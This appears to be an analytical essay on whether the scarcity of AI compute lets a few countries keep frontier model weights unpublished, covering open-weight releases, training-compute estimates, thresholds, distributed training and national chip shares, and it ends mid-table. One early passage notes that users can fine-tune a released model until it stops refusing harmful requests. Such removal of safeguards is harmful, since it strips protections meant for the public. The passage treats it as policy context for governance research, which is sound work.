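# Computing power and the number of countries able to produce frontier AI weights

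## Why a single release defeats a weight restriction, and where computing power comes in

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A modern model passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, and the final values are saved in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware to run it can use, examine and change the model without the maker's consent. Frontier weights are those of a model at or near the best capability that exists at a given date, so which weights count as frontier changes as the technology improves.

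Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to it. Others publish it for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example of the first approach, and Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of the second. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers leave out the training data and the training code (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). Outsiders can then run and alter the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

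Nobody can undo an open-weight release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it, copy it and post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make users install it. Users can also remove built-in safeguards by training the model a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. A government that discovers a danger a month after release therefore cannot recall the model, so any rule has to apply before release.

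People disagree about what that rule should be. Open weights let outside researchers audit a model, let hospitals or firms run it without sending data away, and let poorer developers build on work they could not afford to do themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which demonstrated safety decides how openly a developer may release. But if a government requires weights above some level of capability to stay private, its law binds only the developers under its jurisdiction. If a developer elsewhere publishes comparable weights, anyone can download them, including people in the country that made the rule.

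### The weakest link

Economists have studied goods with this structure. A public good, such as clean air, is one that everybody enjoys once it exists. In the usual theory, the total is the sum of what each person contributes, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that the sum is only one possibility. If each person looks after one link of a chain, the community gets only as much strength as the weakest link has, so any one person can limit what everyone gets. Hirshleifer (1985), a short correction to the paper, gives this rule as X = min xᵢ. If there is a single prize and one person's success wins it for all, the community gets the largest contribution, X = max xᵢ, which Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule.

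In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) applied the same distinction to states. Some global goods depend on the states that contribute the least, while others need only one state or a few to supply them. Eradicating a disease is the standard weakest-link case, because no country is permanently rid of polio while it still circulates anywhere.

Keeping frontier weights out of public reach is a weakest-link problem, because it works only if every party able to produce them withholds them. For anyone who wants the weights public, it is a best-shot problem, because one release is enough.

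A restriction can partly succeed because capability comes in degrees. Suppose three developers in three countries publish models that score 90, 85 and 60 on some test. The best model the world can download scores 90. If a law stops the leading developer from publishing, the best available score falls to 85. If the runner-up had also scored 90, the law would have changed only who published the best model. A restriction is "binding" if it changes which weights the world can download, and not only who publishes them. How much a national rule achieves depends on the gap between the best weights it keeps private and the best weights published beyond its reach.

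Hirshleifer's main result is that voluntary contributions, which tend to fall short of what a community would want, fall short much less under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, since nobody can rely on the efforts of others. But the result assumes that everyone wants the good, which is doubtful when the good is withholding weights. Tse and colleagues count among the benefits of open release that it spreads the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. A government that agrees with them and lets its developers publish is rejecting the common task rather than shirking it. Barrett puts agreements on "what states ought not to do" under a separate heading, mutual restraint, which describes the politics of withholding better than disease eradication does, even though the arithmetic is the same.

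Computing power creates a second difference from disease eradication. A country too poor to vaccinate its people endangers a polio campaign, so other countries have to help it. But a country with too few chips to train a frontier model doesn't endanger a weight restriction, because it has no frontier weights to publish. Only capable parties count toward the minimum. One way to keep frontier weights private is therefore to persuade every capable party to withhold them, and another is to keep the number of capable parties small. Keeping the number small also makes persuasion easier, because there are fewer governments to persuade. If each has some independent chance of publishing, having fewer of them also improves the odds that none does.

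### Holdouts

Most countries cannot produce frontier weights. Of those that can, some may withhold them and others publish them. A holdout is a jurisdiction that can produce frontier weights and does not restrict their release.

That definition depends on a country's rules, not on its developers' current practice. If every company in a country keeps its weights private for commercial reasons, the country is still a holdout, since a company can change its mind, as OpenAI did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI released two models in August 2025, its first with open weights since 2019. Withholding also requires protection against theft, because a thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers can publish them. The same report found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may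 be unable to keep out the most capable attackers.

China is an example of publishing near the frontier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE's *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026) describes as the world's largest open-weights model. Whether China is a holdout in the strict sense depends on how close a model must be to the best existing one to count as "at or near" it. A few months' delay may matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the restriction is meant to prevent.

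### What compute is and where it goes

Compute is computing power for AI, and people measure it either as the number of operations performed or as a stock of chips. They count operations in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. They count chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express a mixed collection as the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used American AI chip, with the same total rated arithmetic speed. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e when the group launched that dataset.

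Time connects the two measures. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the number format common in training, and a real training run achieves only part of that. Ten thousand of them, working for 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Half as many chips could do the same work in about twice the time. So a developer short of chips can still finish a given training run, only later, and the frontier may have moved by then.

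AI models need computing power for pre-training, post-training and inference. Pre-training comes first and usually takes longest. The model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data, and picks up general knowledge and patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then turns the model into a capable assistant or agent. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Inference is running the finished model, whether for users or to produce data for more training.

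The balance among the three matters to any attempt to control weights through chips. The same report, from February 2026, found that recent gains in capability had come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pre-training. Inference also limits who can use published weights, even though anyone can download them. Tse and colleagues note that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, so they expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

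### The argument in seven premises

The case for relying on the scarcity of compute goes as follows.

1. Producing frontier weights takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Only a few jurisdictions hold that much.
3. Those who control the supply of AI chips can keep others from getting them.
4. A state that they shut out cannot soon make enough comparable chips of its own.
5. Nor can it produce frontier weights with much less compute, through better methods or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
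6. The scarcity stays where the controls apply. If the hard part of making a frontier model moved from large training clusters to something that chip controls do not touch, the controls would guard the wrong thing.
7. The jurisdictions left with enough compute will withhold their frontier weights.

If all seven premises are true, only a few parties are able to produce frontier weights, and all of them withhold those weights. One state, or a few acting together, can then impose a binding restriction without the consent of the rest of the world, but only while the premises stay true. The word "soon" in premise 4 limits that period. If a shut-out state needs ten years to build a chip industry, the restriction can be effective for at most ten years.

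The demand for compute and its concentration (premises 1 and 2) establish that few parties can produce frontier weights today. The power to exclude (premise 3) is supposed to keep that number small. Premises 4 and 5 address the two obvious responses of a state without access, which are to make its own chips or manage with fewer. If any of these premises failed, another party would be able to produce frontier weights and might publish them.

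Premises 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 are factual claims about what training requires, who holds the chips, what an excluded country can build or do without, and where the bottleneck lies. They may be hard to establish, and some are forecasts, but no government can make them true by announcing a policy on weights. Premise 7 is about a choice. A state with every chip it needs may decide that openness serves its industry or its influence abroad, in which case few countries could produce frontier weights but one of them would still release them. Premise 3 is worded as a fact about what chip-controlling states can do, but the conclusion also requires them to do it, and to keep doing it, despite lost sales and strained relations. The argument therefore depends on two decisions, one to exclude other countries from chips and one to withhold weights, and the same government could easily make one without the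 other.

### Four meanings of "where training happens"

Several of the premises refer to jurisdictions that "hold" compute, which is ambiguous. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, separates three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the firms that supply the chips come from. A rule about releasing weights requires a fourth question, where the developer that trains the model is headquartered, because the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

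All four can differ in a single deal, so there can be four correct answers to where a model was trained. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, the Chinese company Tencent is to use 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, leased from the British company Nscale. Any model Tencent trains on those chips would be an example.

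| Meaning of "where" | In this case | What the government there can act on |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Indonesia | The data centre, its permits and its power supply |
| Owner of the chips, here the company leasing them out | United Kingdom | The company that chooses its customers |
| Headquarters of the developer | China | The developer, and its decision to publish |
| Origin of the chip technology | United States | The terms on which the chips are for sale abroad |

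Companies already train models abroad on such terms. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) named Alibaba and ByteDance among those training their latest language models in south-east Asian data centres.

A country's compute total depends on whether chips are counted by where they are or by who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which sorts large machines by country, warns that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since customers can reach many of them through cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) likewise distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Tencent's 6,000 chips in Indonesia add to Indonesia's total if counted by location, but to China's if counted by use. Premise 2, that few jurisdictions hold enough compute, could therefore be true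 when compute is counted by the location of data centres and false when it is counted by which developers have access to them.

A government that can cut off the supply of chips may have no authority over the weights trained on them. The United States can restrict exports of Nvidia's technology, which affects whether Tencent can train a model at all. But once Tencent has the finished weights in China, Chinese law governs any decision to publish them.

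## What a frontier training run needs and whether it must happen in one place

The first of the seven premises is that frontier weights take a very large amount of compute to produce. The leading developers no longer publish how much they use, and according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. But training is repetitive arithmetic, so outsiders can estimate total compute from a few facts about the model or the machines that trained it.

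### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass the model takes in a token and predicts the next one, and each of its parameters (in practice, its weights) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the general rule: multiply the operations in a forward pass by one plus the ratio of backward to forward operations, then by the number of passes. For a language model that comes to 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 operations per parameter per token, so

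C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the FLOP of pre-training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Meta disclosed that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives a training compute of 6 × 4.05×10¹¹ × 1.56×10¹³ ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those that a single token passes through. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the compute to train,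 so a model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute.

The formula covers one successful pre-training run. It leaves out failed attempts, small-scale experiments and post-training, which has taken a growing share of total compute.

### From operations to chips and months

The time a run takes is

T = C / (n × p × u),

where n is the number of chips, p the peak speed of each and u the utilisation, the fraction of that peak which the run achieves. Utilisation falls short of 100 percent mainly because chips wait for data from memory or from each other.

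A training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. Each chip has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so together they perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4×10¹⁹ operations per second and finish the run in 12.5 million seconds. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 1,450 days, nearly four years.

The same formula can be solved for C to estimate it from what is known about the hardware. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, for 90 to 100 days. At a third of their rated speed, those chips would have performed about 2.1×10²⁵ operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

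Training for longer is a weak substitute for having more chips, because the frontier keeps moving during the run. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. By the time the 10,000 chips finished their four-year run, the world's largest run would use nearly 600 times as much compute as when they began. A developer would do better to start later with faster chips and better methods. Epoch AI uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how long a run can sensibly last. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but that trend could end after 2027, and developers would then have to add chips to keep increasing compute.

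A developer also needs more chips than the run itself occupies. Epoch AI researcher Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and estimated OpenAI's whole stock at the time at about 500,000. Giving half the stock to one run for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", in You's words, because the company needs chips to serve customers and to run experiments. This matters less to a state that wants one model for strategic reasons and has no customers to serve.

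### The largest runs

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, probably took the most compute of any model with a public estimate. Bhatia (2026), in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, an Italian translation of a New York Times article, estimates that it took almost 10²⁷ operations, about fifty times as many as GPT-4. OpenAI has said much less. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the architecture but said Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

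The two figures are consistent. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's boss, identified the chips as Grace Blackwells. Each has about two and a half times the rated speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them at 40 percent utilisation would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days. Huang also said that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

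Before Astra, the largest run Epoch AI had recorded was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size, the same as in the worked example above, uses about 350 million H100-hours and costs about $700 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's estimates, also puts the most expensive runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

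Owning the machines costs far more than renting them for five months. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. At the same ratios, a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would cost $5 billion and draw about 160 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken New Carlisle as the largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a little more than threefold growth a year.

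Fivefold growth in the largest run outpaces growth in the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. To stay at the frontier, a developer must therefore run its chips for longer or claim a larger share of the world's supply each year. That favours the few who can already buy in bulk, but it can't go on indefinitely. Energy may also limit growth. Bhatia reports that the energy used by the largest runs is doubling every year, and that researchers expect a single such run in 2030 to need energy on the scale of what New York uses now.

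### What open-weight developers have used

Open-weight developers tend to disclose more, so the figures for their models are firmer than those for the closed ones.

| Model | Developer | Launch | Weights at launch | Training FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | September 2026 | Private | almost 10²⁷ | Estimate; only the rough number of chips is disclosed |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | July 2025 | Private | about 5×10²⁶ | Estimate |
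| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | July 2024 | Published | 3.8×10²⁵ | Calculated from disclosed parameters and tokens |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia, US | June 2024 | Published | 1.8×10²⁵ | Calculated from disclosed parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | December 2024 | Published | 3.3×10²⁴ | Calculated from disclosed active parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2025 | Published | 3.0×10²⁴ | Calculated from disclosed active parameters and tokens |

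Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which only 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Grok 4, released the same month, took about 170 times as much compute, but the two estimates aren't fully comparable because Grok 4's includes a great deal of post-training, which the formula used for Kimi K2 leaves out. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 is bigger and presumably took more compute than Kimi K2, but its total size isn't enough to calculate how much.

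DeepSeek also disclosed that it pre-trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Most governments could afford that number of chips, though many universities could not.

If compute alone determined capability, then at fivefold growth a year, a model trained with a tenth of the frontier's compute would be 17 months behind, and one trained with a 170th would be more than three years behind. Measured lags are much shorter. In cyber capabilities, a demanding field, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI. The difference may come from better methods, which keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires, and from learning from other models' outputs. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for the best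 model at a given date but much weaker for a model half a year behind it.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

The number of countries that can produce frontier weights depends on how much training compute counts as frontier, and on whether that threshold is fixed or moves. A fixed threshold is a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and a US framework of January 2025, since abandoned, used 10²⁶ FLOP. A moving threshold is a fraction of the largest training run to date, such as a tenth.

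Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP makes it possible to try both. The largest run on the list is xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP. The following counts group the developers by where they are headquartered.

| Threshold | Countries with a developer above it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | 4 |
| 2×10²⁵ FLOP | United States, China, France | 3 |
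| 3×10²⁵ FLOP | United States, China | 2 |
| A tenth of the largest run (4.6×10²⁵ FLOP) | United States | 1 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | United States | 1 |

Saudi Arabia is included because of a model from the oil company Aramco, and France because of Mistral. Both cases are close to the threshold, and much of the evidence is also borderline. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true figure. China is in the third row because of one such uncertain estimate, for GLM-4-Plus from the company Zhipu. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believed were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, though it could not rule out that they used more.

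DeepSeek doesn't appear on the list. Its V3 model used less than a hundredth of Grok 3's compute, so even a very generous moving threshold would have classed China's best-known open-weight developer as incapable. This kind of count shows who has made large runs, but it misses developers who produce strong models with small runs and those who have the chips for a large run but have not yet used them on a single model.

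Fixed and relative compute thresholds are likely to give increasingly different counts of frontier models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects total spending on AI compute and divides it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Two public models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in April 2025, and the paper projects 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. However, it projects that the median number of new models each year within a factor of ten of the largest run will stay between 14 and 16.

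Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result using a different method, which starts from investment in the largest cluster. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It projects only 11 models in 2030 that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with a historical median of three a year. The more extreme scenarios for 2030 range from three such models to 56.

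The number of countries is smaller than these counts of models, because one company may release several models a year and 15 near-frontier models could come from two countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reports that in August 2026 the United States and China accounted for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. But the biggest runs account for most of that compute, so several other countries could have passed 10²⁵ FLOP and still have only a tiny share.

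Finishing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation takes about 29,000 H100s. A country that has them in 2026 can pass the fixed threshold from then on with the same machines. It also reaches about a tenth of Astra's estimated compute, but if the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year, staying at a tenth takes the equivalent of 145,000 H100s in 2027 and more than 700,000 in 2028. Meanwhile, the fixed threshold becomes easy for the leaders to pass. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 every month, and expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

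The right threshold depends on why a government withholds weights. If it wants to preserve a lead over rivals, only models near the best matter, so the threshold should move as the best models improve. If it wants to keep a particular ability out of public hands, such as competent help with a biological weapon, the threshold should stay at a fixed level of capability, because that ability is just as dangerous after better models exist. More countries cross a fixed threshold every year, even if the number at the frontier never grows.

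A moving threshold keeps countries out only while the largest training run keeps growing. If limits on money, power or chip supply stopped that growth at, say, 10²⁸ FLOP, every country that kept buying chips could eventually do a run at least a tenth as large.

### Training across many sites

Developers have put the chips for a frontier training run in one building or campus, because ordinary training requires constant communication between the chips. In principle they could be anywhere, provided they worked as one machine.

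There are two reasons for this. First, a frontier model is too big for the memory of one chip, so developers split it across many chips, which must pass intermediate results to each other as each token moves through the layers. This requires the very fast links found inside a data centre. Second, developers run many copies of the model at once, each on different text. After every step, which may take a few seconds, all the copies must average their proposed adjustments so that they remain identical.

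Only the averaging can easily be done over long distances, and it still needs a lot of bandwidth. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange moves 2 terabytes per copy. On a 100-megabit internet connection, that takes about 44 hours. To finish in ten seconds, a site would need a connection of 1.6 terabits per second, which is 16,000 times as fast.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2023), short for distributed low-communication training, proposed a way for sites to exchange data less often. Each site trains its own full copy of the model independently for many steps, typically hundreds, then sends out the difference between its new weights and those it started from. A second optimisation procedure averages the differences from all sites and applies the result to the shared model, and every site begins again from there. In the paper's experiments, eight workers exchanging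 data 500 times less often matched the quality of ordinary training. If sites exchanged data every 500 steps and each step took ten seconds, the trillion-parameter model above would need about 3.2 gigabits per second, which a data centre can buy from a telecoms company.

The models in those experiments were small, and communicating less often can reduce accuracy. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model over connections of 100 and 200 megabits per second. With eight workers and an exchange every 100 steps, the chips spent only 36 percent of their time computing on the slower connection. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised that to 85 percent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, worsened from 18.65 to 28.17. Doubling the workers to 16 made both figures worse. One of the paper's own variants kept nearly all of DiLoCo's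 accuracy (a perplexity of 18.80) but left the chips idle about as much on the slower connection. Another let the chips keep computing while data were in transit, which made training much faster in elapsed time but reduced accuracy more.

Public training runs over the internet have been far below frontier scale. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect coordinated across three continents in late 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. By the standard formula, its training took 6×10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Astra's estimated total. A successor using a hundred times as much compute would exceed DeepSeek-V3 but still be below 1 percent of Astra. These calculations do not rule out a run of that size, and research continues on making such runs tolerate machine failures, as in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

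Companies with their own fibre have done much larger training runs across multiple sites. Google's 2023 technical report on Gemini 1.0 describes training the largest version, Ultra, across several data centres with ordinary step-by-step averaging, which the company's network was fast enough to support. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 5×10²⁵ FLOP, around 800 times as much as INTELLECT-1. A single modern fibre pair can carry tens of terabits per second, so distance is a modest obstacle for a firm that can lay or lease its own lines. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketched a 10-gigawatt cluster in the eastern United States, with data centres beside 23 existing power plants connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It spread the cluster out because it found no single location with that much electricity to spare.

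### Who can take part, and where the run happens

Spreading a training run over many sites hardly changes the number of chips it needs. A country with 100,000 H100s spread across ten towns can now train a model that once required having them all on a single campus, but a country with only 10,000 would still need four years. Slow links between sites also lower utilisation, so the same work takes more chips or more time.

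Home computers don't get around this either. Under DiLoCo, each site must hold the whole model, and training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for a trillion parameters. That is the memory of 200 H100s, so each site in such a run would have to be at least a small data centre.

Training across several sites helps states or companies that have enough chips in total but not in one place. Several mid-sized countries could pool their clusters, or a developer could rent capacity in several countries at once. Ten partners with 10,000 H100s each could in principle finish the 5×10²⁶ run in about five months if their links kept utilisation at 40 percent. Nobody has shown this at close to that scale over ordinary connections, though Gemini's training suggests it is feasible with dedicated fibre.

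Pooling computing power across countries makes the weights harder to withhold. Since each site holds a full copy, a run shared among ten countries leaves the finished weights in ten jurisdictions, any of which could publish them. The partners could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, but then data would have to cross the slow links between sites at every training step.

The law has no single answer to where such a run happens. Rules about hardware apply to particular places. An October 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on large computing clusters, defined as machines in a single data centre with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would not have had to be reported. Linked data centres abroad raise the same problem for US export rules. A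 limit on the compute used at each site has a similar gap, because a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP spread evenly over ten countries uses only 5×10²⁵ in each.

Rules about models can avoid that gap by counting the whole run. The EU's threshold applies to the total compute used to make a model, wherever the chips are, and its duties fall on the provider that puts the model on the European market. But as Kumar and Manning note, neither the EU nor the United States would apply its rules to a model that a developer trains and offers only elsewhere, such as in China. Europeans can download an open-weight model, so the AI Act may well legally cover its release. But a regulator can do little to a developer with no staff or assets in Europe, and the weights are already public by the time it can act.

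## Which countries hold the computing power

No government publishes a register of AI chips, so researchers testing whether only a few jurisdictions hold enough of them (premise 2) have to estimate national shares from trade records, company accounts or news about individual data centres. These estimates agree fairly well that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute, but for China they range from 5 to 15 percent.

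### Counting by trade, by owner and by cluster

The newest estimate uses trade records to track chips. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips (joining each processor to its memory and mounting both on a base), so trade records show where the chips go next. Epoch AI combined such records with data on domestic production in an "imports explorer", launched in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the explorer, puts the American share of compute added in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. According to the same report, China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, well above its share of computing power,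 because Chinese buyers rely more on slower chips.

This method counts chips by where they were shipped, not by who uses them. It also depends on what traders declare, but false declarations can show up as a mismatch between two countries' records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

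Another approach is to estimate who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates total sales of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, then divides them among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's own study of large data centres. By this estimate, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Google owned about a quarter. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

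Those five companies also have data centres outside the United States, so their 71 percent doesn't measure how much computing power is located in the country. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese chipmakers other than Huawei, such as Cambricon.

The oldest of the three estimates comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for which Pilz and colleagues used public sources to record the chips, owner and location of about 500 large clusters. In May 2025, Epoch AI used this dataset to estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of global cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, and Chinese owners disclose little.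 Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The survey gives a lower bound on China's computing power, but China's share could still be below 15 percent, because the survey also missed most American clusters. That figure would be too high if the survey found a larger fraction of China's machines than of America's.

### Why China's share ranges from 5 to 15 percent

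Smuggling may account for most of the difference between a Chinese share of 5 percent and one of 10 percent. Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a share of just over 5 percent is a little more than a million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China by then, with a median of 660,000. The world total already includes these chips under other owners, so counting the median amount as China's raises its share to between 8 and 9 percent. The ends of the range give about 7 and 13 percent.

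The survey's 15 percent is also from an earlier date. China's share of ownership has fallen, as American companies have bought chips faster than Chinese companies have.

Comparisons of computing power also depend on the unit. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chips to H100e by their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers if a chip has no 8-bit mode. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a chip that equals it at 16 bits but lacks an 8-bit mode counts as half an H100, even though both are rated equally fast for training a 16-bit model. By rated speed, Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of China's legally acquired AI compute, but Epoch AI cautions that the ratings may not match performance in use.

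None of these three methods counts the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. An estimate based on demand could, because a model needs the same amount of compute whether its chips are in Guizhou or Malaysia. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to count every chip that China had procured by any route. ChinaTalk also planned a companion article that would deduce the total from what Chinese models need for training and use.

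Estimates of the national ratio of American to Chinese computing power vary. The cluster survey gives 5 to 1, the imports explorer about 7 to 1, and the ownership data more than 13 to 1 even counting only the five big American companies. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the American advantage in AI supercomputing capacity at 5 to 1 in 2025, and its late 2026 study put the national ratio at about 8 to 1. Part of that increase may come from better data, but the imports explorer also points to a real widening of the gap.

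Whichever figure is right, China has far more compute than any country except the United States. A 10 percent share would be about 2 million H100 equivalents. A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would use about 290,000 H100s, or roughly a seventh of that share, for 100 days.

### What one developer can use

A country's chips belong to many companies, which use them for many things besides training language models. In its late-2026 study, the Institute for Progress compared developers as well as countries, and found that the five leading American developers had on average about ten times the compute of the five leading Chinese ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, narrowed the gap by renting chips abroad. State of AI's *Compute Index* mentions one cluster that ByteDance rents from Aolani Cloud in Malaysia.

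Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five American developers with the most were using in December 2025, including for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
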